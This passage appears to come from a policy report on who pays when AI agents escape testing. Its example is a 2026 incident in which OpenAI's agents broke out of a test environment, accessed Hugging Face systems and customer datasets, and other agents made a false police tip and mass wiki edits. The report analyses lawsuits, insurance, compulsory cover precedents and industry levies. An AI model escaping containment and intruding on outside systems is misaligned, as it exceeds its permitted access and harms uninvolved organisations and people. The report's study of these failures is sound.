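The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had confirmed by September 30 that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny. It has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency can act against practices that are deceptive, or that cause consumers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid. This law may cover a false promise about safety more easily than an attack on a business. Anthropic has said that the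 investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios.

State officials have also demanded information. In August, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "massive" data breach. That description seems exaggerated, since Hugging Face found that agents had accessed five customer datasets. Alabama had already joined a coalition of states pressing OpenAI about the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states.

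### Why the main victim hasn't sued

Hugging Face is not a party to the LASST case and has not brought its own. It would be a stronger plaintiff than LASST, because it owns the computers that the agents broke into and could claim the cost of its investigation.

Hugging Face may have decided that a lawsuit would cost more than it would bring in. Its lawyers would have to prove knowledge or intent, and OpenAI could ask for Hugging Face's internal documents about the flaws that let the agents in. Hugging Face has also accepted access to OpenAI's models for its security work. Nvidia, which agreed to buy Hugging Face in September, sells chips to AI developers and might not want to take on a lawsuit against one of them. The decision not to sue wouldn't prove that Hugging Face's losses were small.

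The company still has time to change its mind and sue, because CFAA claims generally expire after two years and section 502 claims after three. It could also settle privately with OpenAI, which might then pay for some of the harm without anyone else learning how much.

Smaller victims have even less reason to sue, and developers have not named most of the organisations that their agents entered.

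### European product liability

New European Union rules on defective products treat software, including AI, as a product and make its manufacturer strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

The rules will probably do little for the victims of tests. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't recover the cost of investigating a break-in. The harm must be an injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, and the rules exclude property and data that people use only for their work. Someone might have a claim if an agent deleted their private files, but probably not if it only copied them.

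A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That would seem to protect a developer that tests an unreleased model on its own computers in the United States. If the developer ran the test in Europe, a victim might argue that the test put the model into service because it was the model's first commercial use there, though a test is an odd example of putting a product into service. Testing a model already on sale would instead raise the question of whether a version with its safeguards switched off is still the same product.

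European businesses therefore have to rely mainly on national law, which treats financial losses differently from country to country. France's general rule on fault can cover them, while Germany's main provision protects listed interests such as health and property. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

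### Contracts with evaluation partners

A developer and its evaluation partner can agree in advance how to divide the cost of an accident. Usually one promises to reimburse the other for claims by outsiders (an indemnity). The contract may also cap what each can owe, or say who must check the network and who must watch the logs.

Suppose outsiders win $40 million after a partner misconfigures a network, and the partner has promised to indemnify the developer up to a cap of $2 million. The partner pays $2 million and the developer pays $38 million. The cap keeps the partner in business, but the firm best placed to prevent the error then bears only 5% of the outsiders' loss. If the developer had agreed to indemnify the partner, the partner would bear none of it. In either case, the developer has good reason to do its own check of the network.

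The contract does not bind the victims. In California, a victim can generally recover its whole financial loss from any one of the parties legally responsible for it, and those parties then settle their shares among themselves. A victim would therefore usually pursue the developer, which is more likely to be able to pay. The contract's terms affect how careful each firm is, but they can't shift the loss away from a victim that has no valid claim.

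Firms usually keep these contracts confidential. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs to its procedures as though it alone were responsible. That is a commitment about safety and doesn't show that Anthropic has agreed to pay Irregular's share.

### What investors learn

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about their main risks, but their warnings about AI are often general. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems and harm its brands and revenue. Readers cannot use such a warning to estimate what it would cost if an AI agent escaped its test environment.

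More specific rules may not cover the harm either. Listed companies must report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, but the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information. A developer whose agent damaged only a stranger's computers might therefore have nothing to report. An incident also has to matter to investors, and a $5 million loss that would ruin a small victim could be too small to mention in the accounts of a company worth hundreds of billions.

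Accounting rules have a similar gap. A company generally has to set money aside for a lawsuit if it will probably lose and can estimate the amount. If no one has sued, it usually doesn't have to mention the possible claim unless it thinks someone probably will sue. So if a developer's accounts list no amount for such claims, that is weak evidence that outsiders lost little.

### Reading the filings as evidence

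Complaints set out what plaintiffs hope to prove. They can show which legal theories lawyers consider promising, and may contain facts that a developer hadn't published, but no judge has tested the allegations in the two California cases.

Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. LASST's statement that about 700 agents took part in the attack repeats their figure and doesn't independently confirm it. LASST's claims about what OpenAI's staff knew are more original, but they are inferences from the same record. Law360's headline, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, rightly attributes the claim about OpenAI's knowledge to the lawsuit.

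If the cases continue, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, which could show whether anyone understood the danger before July 11. The cases are less likely to reveal what the attack cost, because LASST isn't asking for damages and the state can seek penalties without proving how much Hugging Face spent on repairs. Either case could end in a settlement in which OpenAI admits nothing.

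## Insurance: what the market covers and what compulsory cover has done

Two kinds of insurance policy could pay for a testing accident. A victim's cyber policy pays for the victim's investigation and repairs, whoever caused the accident. This spreads the loss among the insurer's customers but gives the developer no reason to be careful. A developer's liability policy pays the damages the developer owes to outsiders, and it can encourage care if the premium depends on how well the developer contains its tests.

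### The victim's cyber policy

Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that Hugging Face has cyber insurance. The company has not publicly disclosed a claim. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue, but it would face the same legal obstacles as Hugging Face. If the insurer never sued OpenAI, the cost would stay with the insurer and its customers, including Hugging Face if its premium went up.

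The insurer might also refuse to pay. Rosanes writes that most current policies cover an attack only if it involved an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code deployed by a human. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. On that reading, cover would depend on whether a human was behind the attack, and the victim may be unable to find that out, as Hugging Face was at first.

Even a valid claim may leave the victim with most of the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of losses in the average breach. The volunteers who undo agents' edits on a wiki probably have no such insurance.

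### How a premium can reward care

Suppose the law made the developer in the earlier invented example pay for all the harm to outsiders, and the developer insured the whole $40 million. If the premium did not depend on how careful the developer was, it would again consider only its own $10 million loss and spend $0.69 million on containment. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. An insurer can reduce moral hazard by making the developer pay the first part of each loss, called a deductible, or by tying the premium to the quality of containment.

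| $ millions | Flat premium | Flat premium, $10 million deductible | Premium tied to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on containment | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| Probability of an incident | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Premium | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Developer's expected cost, including premium | 5.69 | 3.89 | 3.30 |

The table assumes that the insurer knows the risk and breaks even. Victims receive full compensation in all three cases, so the developer pays for its carelessness through the premium. If it could prove that it was careful, it would save $2.39 million, so it would gain from any audit that cost less than that.

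Insurers can also require precautions, inspect policyholders, fund safety research or reject claims from customers that broke the terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. But if an insurer rejected a small evaluation partner's claim because nobody had checked the network, the partner's victims might go unpaid.

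Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If victims recover only part of their losses, even a premium that perfectly reflects how well a developer contains its agents gives the developer too little incentive to contain them. No court has yet made a developer pay for an escaped agent, so the premium for this risk may currently depend very little on containment.

### Why the risk is hard to price

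To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and what they cost. It doesn't know what an incident in agent testing would cost outsiders. Even if it knew that each one would cost them $40 million, the right premium for 10,000 runs could be anywhere between about $1.7 million and $25 million at the incident rates consistent with Anthropic's July search.

Waiting for more data may not help much. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to affect prices. They want insurers to test the systems directly instead of relying on past losses. Direct testing is difficult when developers restrict access to their most capable models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to *The Insurance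 Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

Insurance also costs more when many policyholders can suffer losses at once. An insurer with 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year, would expect to pay $100 million a year. If the losses were independent, its payments would exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If one faulty AI model could instead hit all 1,000 policyholders at once, the expected payment would be the same, but the insurer would have to pay $10 billion in one year out of 100. It would need to hold far more capital, which policyholders would pay for through higher premiums.

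Insurance for testing would have this problem in a different form, because there are too few frontier developers for an insurer to build a large pool of independent customers. Several of them also used the same evaluation partner, so one configuration error could produce claims on several policies.

### Exclusions

Many existing policies may cover accidents with AI agents because their wording doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and Cristian Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit cover for agents and benefits if companies distrust silent cover.

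Insurers have started to remove the silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three forms that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions during the year.

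Insurers that file an exclusion don't have to use it, and many may not have. AIG, one of those that filed, said it had no current plans to. The Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Reported approval rates differ. Allen writes that states have approved more than 80% of the requests, while Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%. Both could be right if many filings in the second count were still pending.

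These exclusions probably matter less for hacking tests than for most other uses of AI. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and many already excluded electronic data, so they would be unlikely to pay for an investigation like Hugging Face's. W.R. Berkley has introduced a more relevant exclusion for professional liability and directors' insurance. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would leave an AI developer with very little cover.

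Cyber policies still generally cover security breaches that involve AI, but some insurers cap cover for AI-related losses at a small part of the policy's limit. After the July attack, a post-mortem with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a company's own AI agent does.

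The summer's incidents may have encouraged a move towards AI exclusions that was already under way. Allen describes exclusion as the insurance market's response to the incidents, but his main example, Verisk's confirmation that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, came 11 days before OpenAI identified its models as the attackers. In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, still thought insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

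The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that concerns about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a dedicated market to develop, as one had for cyber risks.

### Specialist cover

That market is small. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer. AIUC, whose launch Fortune (2025) reported, sells up to $50 million and requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, with new technical tests every quarter. Munich Re's aiSure policy pays out when an AI system's performance falls below an agreed level.

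These policies are mainly for companies that sell or use AI products and worry about false answers, leaked data or lawsuits from customers. Rosanes found none designed for a containment failure like OpenAI's. AIUC-1 also focuses on agents used by businesses and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A $25 million policy could still help an evaluation partner if an insurer were willing to cover escaped agents.

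### What frontier developers can buy

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one source thought the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers lacked enough capacity to cover companies that supply AI models. According to Sellers (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

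Copyright claims and possible catastrophes account for much of this shortage. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much the company will pay from its own funds. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face probably costs far less than $300 million, so a developer insuring against one is more likely to have a problem with its policy's wording than with the limit.

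OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves, either by setting aside investors' money or through a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to cover its own risks. A captive that keeps all the risk creates no moral hazard, because the developer still pays for its own accidents. But it leaves no outside insurer with a reason to inspect the tests.

### Whether cyber insurance improved security

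Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for using insurers to make companies' computers safer. According to Allen, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed in this role. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, not on security. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

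Allen blames the failure on missing infrastructure. He says insurers couldn't see inside their customers' networks, didn't pool their data systematically and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. His research had funding from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed organisations to verify AI systems, and his diagnosis supports that remedy. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form.

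Some evidence also points to improvement. Ransomware losses drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021, and many insurers then insisted on multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Trout and colleagues count these minimum requirements as a gain, but think insurers could have reduced the losses by agreeing on them sooner. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 97% of organisations with a cyber policy said they had improved their defences to help their insurance position. Sophos sells such defences, and the survey doesn't show how many break-ins the improvements prevented.

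Insurers have done better in medicine. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims data after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used the data to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, although better equipment must also have contributed. Anaesthetists treat millions of patients in similar ways, and injured patients often sue, so insurers had many comparable claims to study. Hacking tests have so far produced a handful of known incidents and no known compensation claims from victims.

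Insurance could reduce what outsiders learn from accidents. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that lawyers sometimes hide forensic findings that could prove negligence. Most of what is publicly known about the attack on Hugging Face comes from reports that the companies published or allowed others to publish, and a liability insurer might have advised OpenAI against such disclosure.

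### Nuclear power

Governments sometimes make insurance compulsory for activities that could seriously harm strangers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires every large American nuclear plant to have liability insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. The country has about 95 reactors, so the total available is roughly $16 billion.

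The industry owes nothing beyond that amount. The act then only commits Congress to consider further compensation, without fixing a sum, although Allen describes the federal government as backing both layers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then worth around seven times the American limit.

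The cap is a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the largest possible accidents. Estimates of its annual value per reactor range from about $600,000 (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) to $22 million (two economists, 1990).

The scheme has paid fairly modest claims. Insurers spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and reactor owners have never had to contribute to the second layer. Insurers seem to have judged the danger well. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout and colleagues say was roughly correct. A government report estimated one in every 20,000 years.

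After Three Mile Island, operators also created a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and an institute through which they inspect one another's plants. Plants with good inspection results pay lower premiums. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with much of the later fall in serious incidents, although federal regulators tightened their rules at the same time. The mutual covers damage to operators' own plants, not claims from the public, so its success is better evidence about preventing losses to policyholders than losses to others.

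For AI testing, the most useful feature may be that a nuclear plant's liability cover also protects its contractors and suppliers, so victims don't need to work out which firm made the mistake. A similar policy could cover a developer and its evaluation partner together. Having to contribute after an accident also gives firms a reason to watch one another. A company with one reactor pays only about 1% of the second layer, even if it caused the accident, whereas five AI developers sharing the cost equally would each pay 20%.

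A large fund would do little for the losses seen so far, which are probably well below the first $500 million. Its scope would also be harder to define than that of a nuclear fund. Allen notes that reactors are few, stand in known places and have a single regulator, whereas a faulty AI model can cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Testing resembles the nuclear case more than ordinary AI use does, because only a few companies run the most dangerous tests, but their agents can still reach almost any computer on the internet.

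### Space launches

Since 1988, American law has required rocket companies to cover harm to outsiders, usually through insurance. For each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss. The chance that outsiders' losses will exceed this amount is no more than 1 in 10 million. The company must be able to pay that amount, up to $500 million. The scheme also allowed the government to cover a further $1.5 billion in 1989 prices (more than $3 billion today) if Congress approved the money.

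No launch accident is known to have reached the government's layer. This is weak evidence that insurance made launches safer, because the FAA also licenses them and keeps people away from the flight path. The loss estimates have also had weaknesses. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, the figure it had used since 1988.

Matching cover to the particular test would suit AI. A regulator could require very little cover for an agent on a computer with no network connection, and much more for one with live internet access and its safeguards switched off. This would give developers a reason to choose tests that are easier to contain.

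The calculation would be much harder for AI agents, though. The FAA can work out where debris might fall and how many people live there, but an escaped agent finds its own targets. A developer also couldn't prove such a low risk by counting test runs, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 10 million causes a loss above some amount would take about 30 million independent runs without such a loss. A regulator could instead set a few fixed levels of cover according to what the agent can reach, which would be less precise but easier to apply.

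### Driverless car tests

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. They can use insurance, a bond or proof of their own assets, and the amount doesn't increase with the number of cars.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed the limits of this rule. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, so the settlement for a single victim exceeded the required cover. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information. The suspension almost certainly hurt Cruise more than the settlement did. General Motors, Cruise's main owner, stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year.

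A similar rule for hacking tests would cost little to administer. It would help most with small evaluation partners, which might otherwise be unable to pay a court judgment, and would make no difference to a developer that could easily pay $5 million. Since a company can meet the requirement from its own assets, the rule doesn't guarantee that any insurer will examine the company's precautions.

Victims of car crashes also have advantages that victims of escaped agents lack. They usually know what hit them, and the law clearly lets them claim for injuries. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. Requiring AI developers to prove they can pay damages would achieve little if victims never learned of the intrusion or had no valid claim.

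### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at Oxford University, proposed including the expected harm to the public in the cost of research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research might help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an escaped virus could start one. Projects could be required to carry liability insurance, or a public body could estimate the risk and charge them for it.

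A charge like this would lead a funder to compare an experiment's benefits with its full cost, and researchers who found a safer method would pay less. Like the pollution charge in Shavell's example, it would also work if an accident were too large for any laboratory or insurer to pay for.

The weakness of this approach is that the charge depends on an estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates can differ enormously. In 2014, two public health researchers put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year. A leading flu researcher replied with a calculation that implied less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. If a pandemic cost $1 trillion, the first estimate would justify a charge of $100 million to $1 billion a year, and the second about $30.

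AI tests have one advantage here because small accidents happen often enough to provide some evidence. A charge for ordinary intrusions could start from a rough estimate and change as reports accumulate. The chance that an escaped agent will cause a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, and experts might disagree about it as widely as they did about flu.

Virus research also differs from AI testing in who pays for it. Public bodies fund much virus research and can add a charge to a grant. AI developers mostly pay for their own tests, so a government would need a new law to charge them, and the charge could discourage tests that benefit the public. A grant funder can weigh that benefit directly.

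### Trout's proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) builds on the nuclear precedent to propose compulsory insurance for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for the resulting harm, but only up to a limit, and victims could not sue anyone else.

In his later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he expects insurance to reduce harm most when an accident is catastrophic and its victims aren't customers, because companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters and developers already have some commercial reason to protect their customers.

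He would therefore require a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude, preferably from a specialised mutual. He would not allow a developer to rely on a captive insurer that it alone owned. A mutual's members would have to pay for one another's disasters, so they would have a reason to demand good containment from every member. They would also have enough technical knowledge to judge it.

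Trout and colleagues later outlined what the layers might be. According to Allen, each developer would have about $500 million of private cover, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions above it. If five developers contributed equally to a $20 billion fund, each could owe $4 billion after a disaster. By comparison, the largest American nuclear operator, which has more than 20 reactors, could owe about $3.5 billion under current rules.

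Parts of this scheme would suit hacking tests well. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove intent, knowledge or carelessness. If only the developer were liable, they would not have to work out whether to sue it or its evaluation partner. The partner would then have little reason to be careful, though, unless the developer inspected its work or could recover the damages from it by contract.

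A mutual would be more difficult. Inspectors would need to see details of unreleased models that developers keep from their competitors, so the mutual would need independent staff and strict confidentiality. It would also have only about five members, and each could block rules it found inconvenient. One developer's refusal to join would matter far more than in an industry with dozens of power plants, which is partly why Trout thinks a government would have to make the cover compulsory.

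The scheme would apply to incidents like those of 2026 only if they met its definition of a critical occurrence. OpenAI's agents gained wide access to a platform that millions of people use, so a court might find that they could easily have caused a catastrophe. A false tip to the police or a few thousand edits to a dormant wiki would almost certainly not qualify, and the people who dealt with them would still have to rely on ordinary liability law.

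## Shared defence: voluntary gifts and compulsory levies

Insurance pays for harm after it has happened. Developers could also pay for shared defence, which is security work that protects many parties at once, such as fixing widely used open-source software. A fix to a popular library helps protect everyone who uses it from criminals as well as stray agents, including small platforms and volunteers who would struggle to win compensation in court.

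### Free riding

Suppose a flaw in a free software library would cost each of 1,000 companies $1,000, and fixing it would cost $20,000. The fix is worth $1 million to the companies as a group, but no single company would pay for it. An open-source project gives its fixes to everyone, so each company can hope that another will pay, which economists call free riding.

A larger company that stood to lose $50,000 might pay for the whole fix, as in Varian's total-effort case. But it would not pay the same price for a second fix that saved it only $10,000, however much the other companies would gain.

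OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations before 2014. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. A dozen or so large technology companies soon pledged nearly $4 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects, which they could have afforded to do much earlier.

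AI developers have some selfish reasons to contribute to shared defence, since they run the same software as everyone else. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through flaws in a package server that many other companies also use. Theory therefore predicts that developers will contribute something, but less than the work is worth to everyone combined.

### What developers have given

| Programme | Contribution | Recipients |
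|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | Up to $100 million in model credits | Large companies and suppliers of widely used software |
| Donations alongside Glasswing | $4 million in cash | Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF and the Apache Software Foundation |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI, June 2026) | Engineers' time, subscriptions and credits | 19 open-source projects |
| Codex open source fund (OpenAI) | $1 million in credits | Open-source projects, up to $25,000 each |
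| Open Secure AI Alliance (led by Nvidia, July 2026) | Joint work on open-source security tools | Anyone who can use the tools |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI, September 2026) | $1 billion in subsidised access to models and products | Utilities, local governments, small banks, non-profits and maintainers |

Project Glasswing lets selected organisations search for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The partners listed in the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which could easily pay for such a service themselves. But many other people depend on their software. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

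Anthropic set the participants' price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, $100 million in credits buys 800 billion output tokens. Supplying them probably costs Anthropic less than $100 million, so the credits are worth more to the recipients than they cost Anthropic.

Donors have given less cash. Anthropic's $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, helped start a programme that will run for at least three years. Another $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, brought the total to $1.75 million, towards a goal of $10 million. The Linux Foundation has separately announced $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega and its sister programme OpenSSF will manage. Adding these announcements together could count some money twice, because Alpha-Omega both receives donations and passes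 them on.

Paying to find flaws does little good if nobody has time to fix them. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public record of its findings. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the public record, and only 202 had been fixed. The true number of fixes may have been higher, because Anthropic had not updated the record from May until that week. In November, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (DIGIT, 2026) reported on new research that raised the same concern about fixes.

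If checking and fixing each finding took eight hours at $100 an hour, the whole list would cost about $21 million, or five times Anthropic's cash donations.

OpenAI designed Patch the Planet to avoid passing this work to maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, and write and test fixes. By June, they had found hundreds of problems, and the projects had accepted dozens of fixes. The first participants included curl and Python. The smaller fund described in OpenAI's *Codex open source fund* provides only credits, so projects still have to find the staff time.

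OpenAI also reports that testing itself has benefited outsiders. During a safety evaluation, GPT-5.5 helped find a flaw in the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest, and five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox withdrew.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) makes the largest commitment, offering $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI aims for recipients to use within six months. If 10,000 organisations shared it equally, each would receive $100,000 worth. A small water company might have no one free to act on what the models found, though OpenAI is also offering training and technical help.

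The Open Secure AI Alliance, by contrast, is a plan to build tools together. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of the alliance's members had just urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it gains if more defenders use those models.

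### What Hugging Face asked for and what OpenAI gave

On July 25, after meeting OpenAI's executives, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face publicly asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents had done, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. Two days later, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. It promised a technical report within weeks, according to Ticong (2026), *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*.

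OpenAI partly met the first request. Forlini reports that it gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators could quote from them, and Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI itself published only short extracts. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report contained almost none of the models' own words.

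The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that publishing the records in full would have shown competitors how OpenAI's systems behave without their safeguards. Ticong adds that somebody would first have had to remove passwords and details of flaws that attackers could still use.

OpenAI's August account of the incident doesn't mention the $100 million, and no such grant to Hugging Face appears to have been announced since. The companies may have reached a private agreement. The Daybreak programme is ten times as large as Delangue's request, but it provides OpenAI's own products, and the announcement doesn't mention Hugging Face. Maintainers who use the platform can apply, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee eligibility or funding.

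Hugging Face may also need the computing power less than it did. On September 3, the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) promised stronger infrastructure for the platform.

The Next Web argues that what OpenAI owes depends on what caused the attack. It says the whole field needs new defences if agents can now escape by themselves, but that if engineers misconfigured a sandbox, OpenAI made one mistake and owes an apology, not a fund. But a careless company would normally owe its victim compensation, so a misconfigured sandbox would hardly excuse OpenAI. If agents can escape by themselves, there is reason to share the cost of defence more widely. If only OpenAI paid, Anthropic, Meta and Google would benefit for free, although their own tests had also reached outside systems.

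### The oil spill fund

Governments have dealt with similar problems by making a whole industry contribute. Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 and began to finance it properly after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. A tax of 5 cents a barrel began in 1990 and rose to 8 cents in 2009 and 9 cents in 2017. The 9-cent tax raises a little over $500 million a year on about 6 billion barrels.

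The fund pays for clean-up and damages when nobody knows who spilled the oil, or when the polluter refuses to pay, can't pay or has reached its legal limit on liability. Victims normally ask the polluter first and can claim from the fund after 90 days. The fund then tries to recover the money from the polluter. The law also lets people such as fishermen claim lost earnings when a spill damages waters they don't own. Ordinary negligence law often prevents such claims.

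In 2007, the Government Accountability Office examined 51 spills since 1990 that each cost more than $1 million. Together they cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion. The polluters paid between 72% and 78% of this and the fund paid the rest, so the levy supplemented liability.

The fund has weaknesses. Careful and careless oil companies pay the same rate. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. The 1990 law capped payments at $1 billion per spill, while the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion. Tankers have spilled much less oil since 1990, but the same law required double hulls and increased shipowners' liability, so the tax probably contributed little to the decline.

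### The Superfund taxes

In 1980, Congress began taxing oil and chemical companies to clean up toxic waste sites, through a programme called Superfund. By the early 1990s the taxes were 9.7 cents a barrel on oil, 22 cents to $4.87 a ton on various chemicals, and 0.12% of large companies' income above $2 million. They raised well over a billion dollars a year.

The taxes expired at the end of 1995. The programme used up its reserves by 2003, after which ordinary taxpayers provided most of the public money. Congress restored the chemical taxes in 2022 at double the old rates and the oil tax in 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. Congress's tax staff expected the restored taxes to raise about $26 billion over roughly a decade.

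Superfund also made companies strictly liable for old waste, and often let the government pursue one company for the whole cost of a site, which led to long disputes over who should pay. A 1992 RAND study found that legal and other transaction costs made up 88% of insurers' spending on Superfund claims and 21% of large industrial companies' spending. These costs came from the liability rules, not the taxes. An AI fund could avoid many of them by paying for shared defence without first deciding who caused each problem.

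Superfund does not pay people for illness or lost home value, so a fund can do a lot of useful work without compensating victims.

### Cleaning up infected computers

Germany tried a collective approach to cleaning up botnets, networks of computers that criminals have taken over. From 2010, internet providers told customers when their computers seemed to be infected and referred them to an advice centre, which offered free removal software and help by phone. An industry association ran the centre, and the federal government contributed about €2 million to start it. The scheme shows how collective clean-up can work, but providers joined voluntarily, so it doesn't show how a levy would work.

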